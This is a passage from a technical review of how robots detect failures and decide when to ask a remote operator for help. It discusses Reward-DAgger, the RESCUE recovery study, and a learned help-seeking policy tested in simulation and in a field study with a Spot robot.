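Reward-DAgger reacts to evidence of failure rather than predicting it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the long window triggers a request. The long window also cannot trigger until it contains 225 estimates. This delay may be acceptable when a robot misses a block, but not when it is about to drop a glass.

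*RESCUE* shows how little time there can be to prevent a failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state throughout each run, then restarted from those states to see which failures were still avoidable. Of 66 failures by one policy, only 14 had any saved state from which the policy was still likely to succeed alone. In those 14, the last such state came at a median of step 44 out of 220.

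A scripted recovery, in which the robot paused and backed away before continuing, raised the number of recoverable failures to 33 and moved the median to step 64. The alarm based on hand movement came at step 133 on average. The delay may matter less for Reward-DAgger, because it uses a better progress score than hand movement and a skilled person could probably rescue more runs than the script.

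The number of false alarms worth accepting also depends on the available response to an alarm. If the robot could only stop and start again, and a reset took as long as ten typical successful runs, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. Preventing a failure was worth little in that simulation because failures wasted time but caused no damage.

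### Predicting whether help would work

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* presents a help-seeking policy for robots that explore places such as tunnels while a remote operator supervises and can suggest where to go next. The policy takes into account the effect of the operator's response.

A neural network receives the robot's recent movement, the area it has explored, the time since its last request and a map of nearby obstacles. The network estimates the long-term value of continuing alone and of asking for help, and the robot asks when the second value is higher. The network also learns to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make after a person helps. Learning these predictions improves the information the network uses to estimate the two values, but the predictions themselves do not trigger requests.

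The researchers trained the network on 134 simulated exploration missions. If a person responded to a request and the explored area then grew by Δ, the training reward was

1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ))

If the robot made no progress after receiving help, the reward was −1. If nobody responded, a request earned 1 when the robot stayed stuck and −1 when it made progress by itself. The network therefore learned to avoid asking for help when people could not help the robot make progress.

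Suppose a robot is equally likely to fail at a blocked junction and in deep mud, and its policies disagree equally in both places. A person can suggest a route around the junction 80% of the time but can free the robot from the mud only 10% of the time. A disagreement threshold would treat both situations the same way, but a policy that estimates the value of help would ask at the junction first.

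However, the reward does not account for the value of the person's time. It is 8.3 when help is followed by 1 m² of new area and 10.9 when it is followed by 5 m², whether the person is idle or busy with another robot. An operator with a tight budget could have the robot ask only when the value of asking exceeds the value of continuing by a set margin, but the researchers did not test this.

The reward also treats progress that the robot might have made anyway as a result of help. To measure the effect of help, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it. The robot explored an average of 7.7 m² more with help.

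In simulation, the learned policy explored 232 m² with help from simulated experts, compared with 199 m² for a rule-based alert. A simpler rule used only the two predictions, asking for help when expected progress was below 0.2 alone and above 0.2 with help. It explored 219 m², about three fifths of the learned policy's improvement over the alert, and achieved nearly the same share with simulated novices. Predicting the two outcomes and comparing each with a cutoff therefore seems enough to get much of the benefit. The simulated experts and novices always responded immediately.

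### The field study

Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking objects it had detected. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with rule-based alerts and one with the learned policy. The rule-based system raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored no new area in 10 seconds.

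| Average per session | No alerts | Rule-based alerts | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy explored 14% more area than the rule-based system with 37% fewer alerts. Most of the reduction was in alerts that led to no useful help. Multiplying the averages gives about four of these per session for the learned policy and nine for the rules, compared with about seven and eight useful alerts. People also reported a lower workload with the learned policy. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions, nor did recovery time after an alert, which was 11 seconds with the learned policy and 14 with the rules.

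The comparison of useful alerts is somewhat biased towards the learned policy. An alert counted as useful if a person intervened and the robot made measurable progress before the next alert or the end of the session. The average gap is about 35 seconds with 17 alerts in ten minutes and about 56 seconds with 10.7, so the robot had more time to make progress when there were fewer alerts. Explored area is not subject to this bias. Most participants were novices, and all the sessions used the same kind of exploration task, so results might differ with experienced operators or other tasks.

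The study does not show whether the learned policy would outperform ensemble disagreement, because the baseline used only motion and progress rules. These rules are closer to Reward-DAgger's, though much cruder. They also request help when progress stops, without considering whether a person can restart it. In the field study, 53% of such requests were not followed by useful help.
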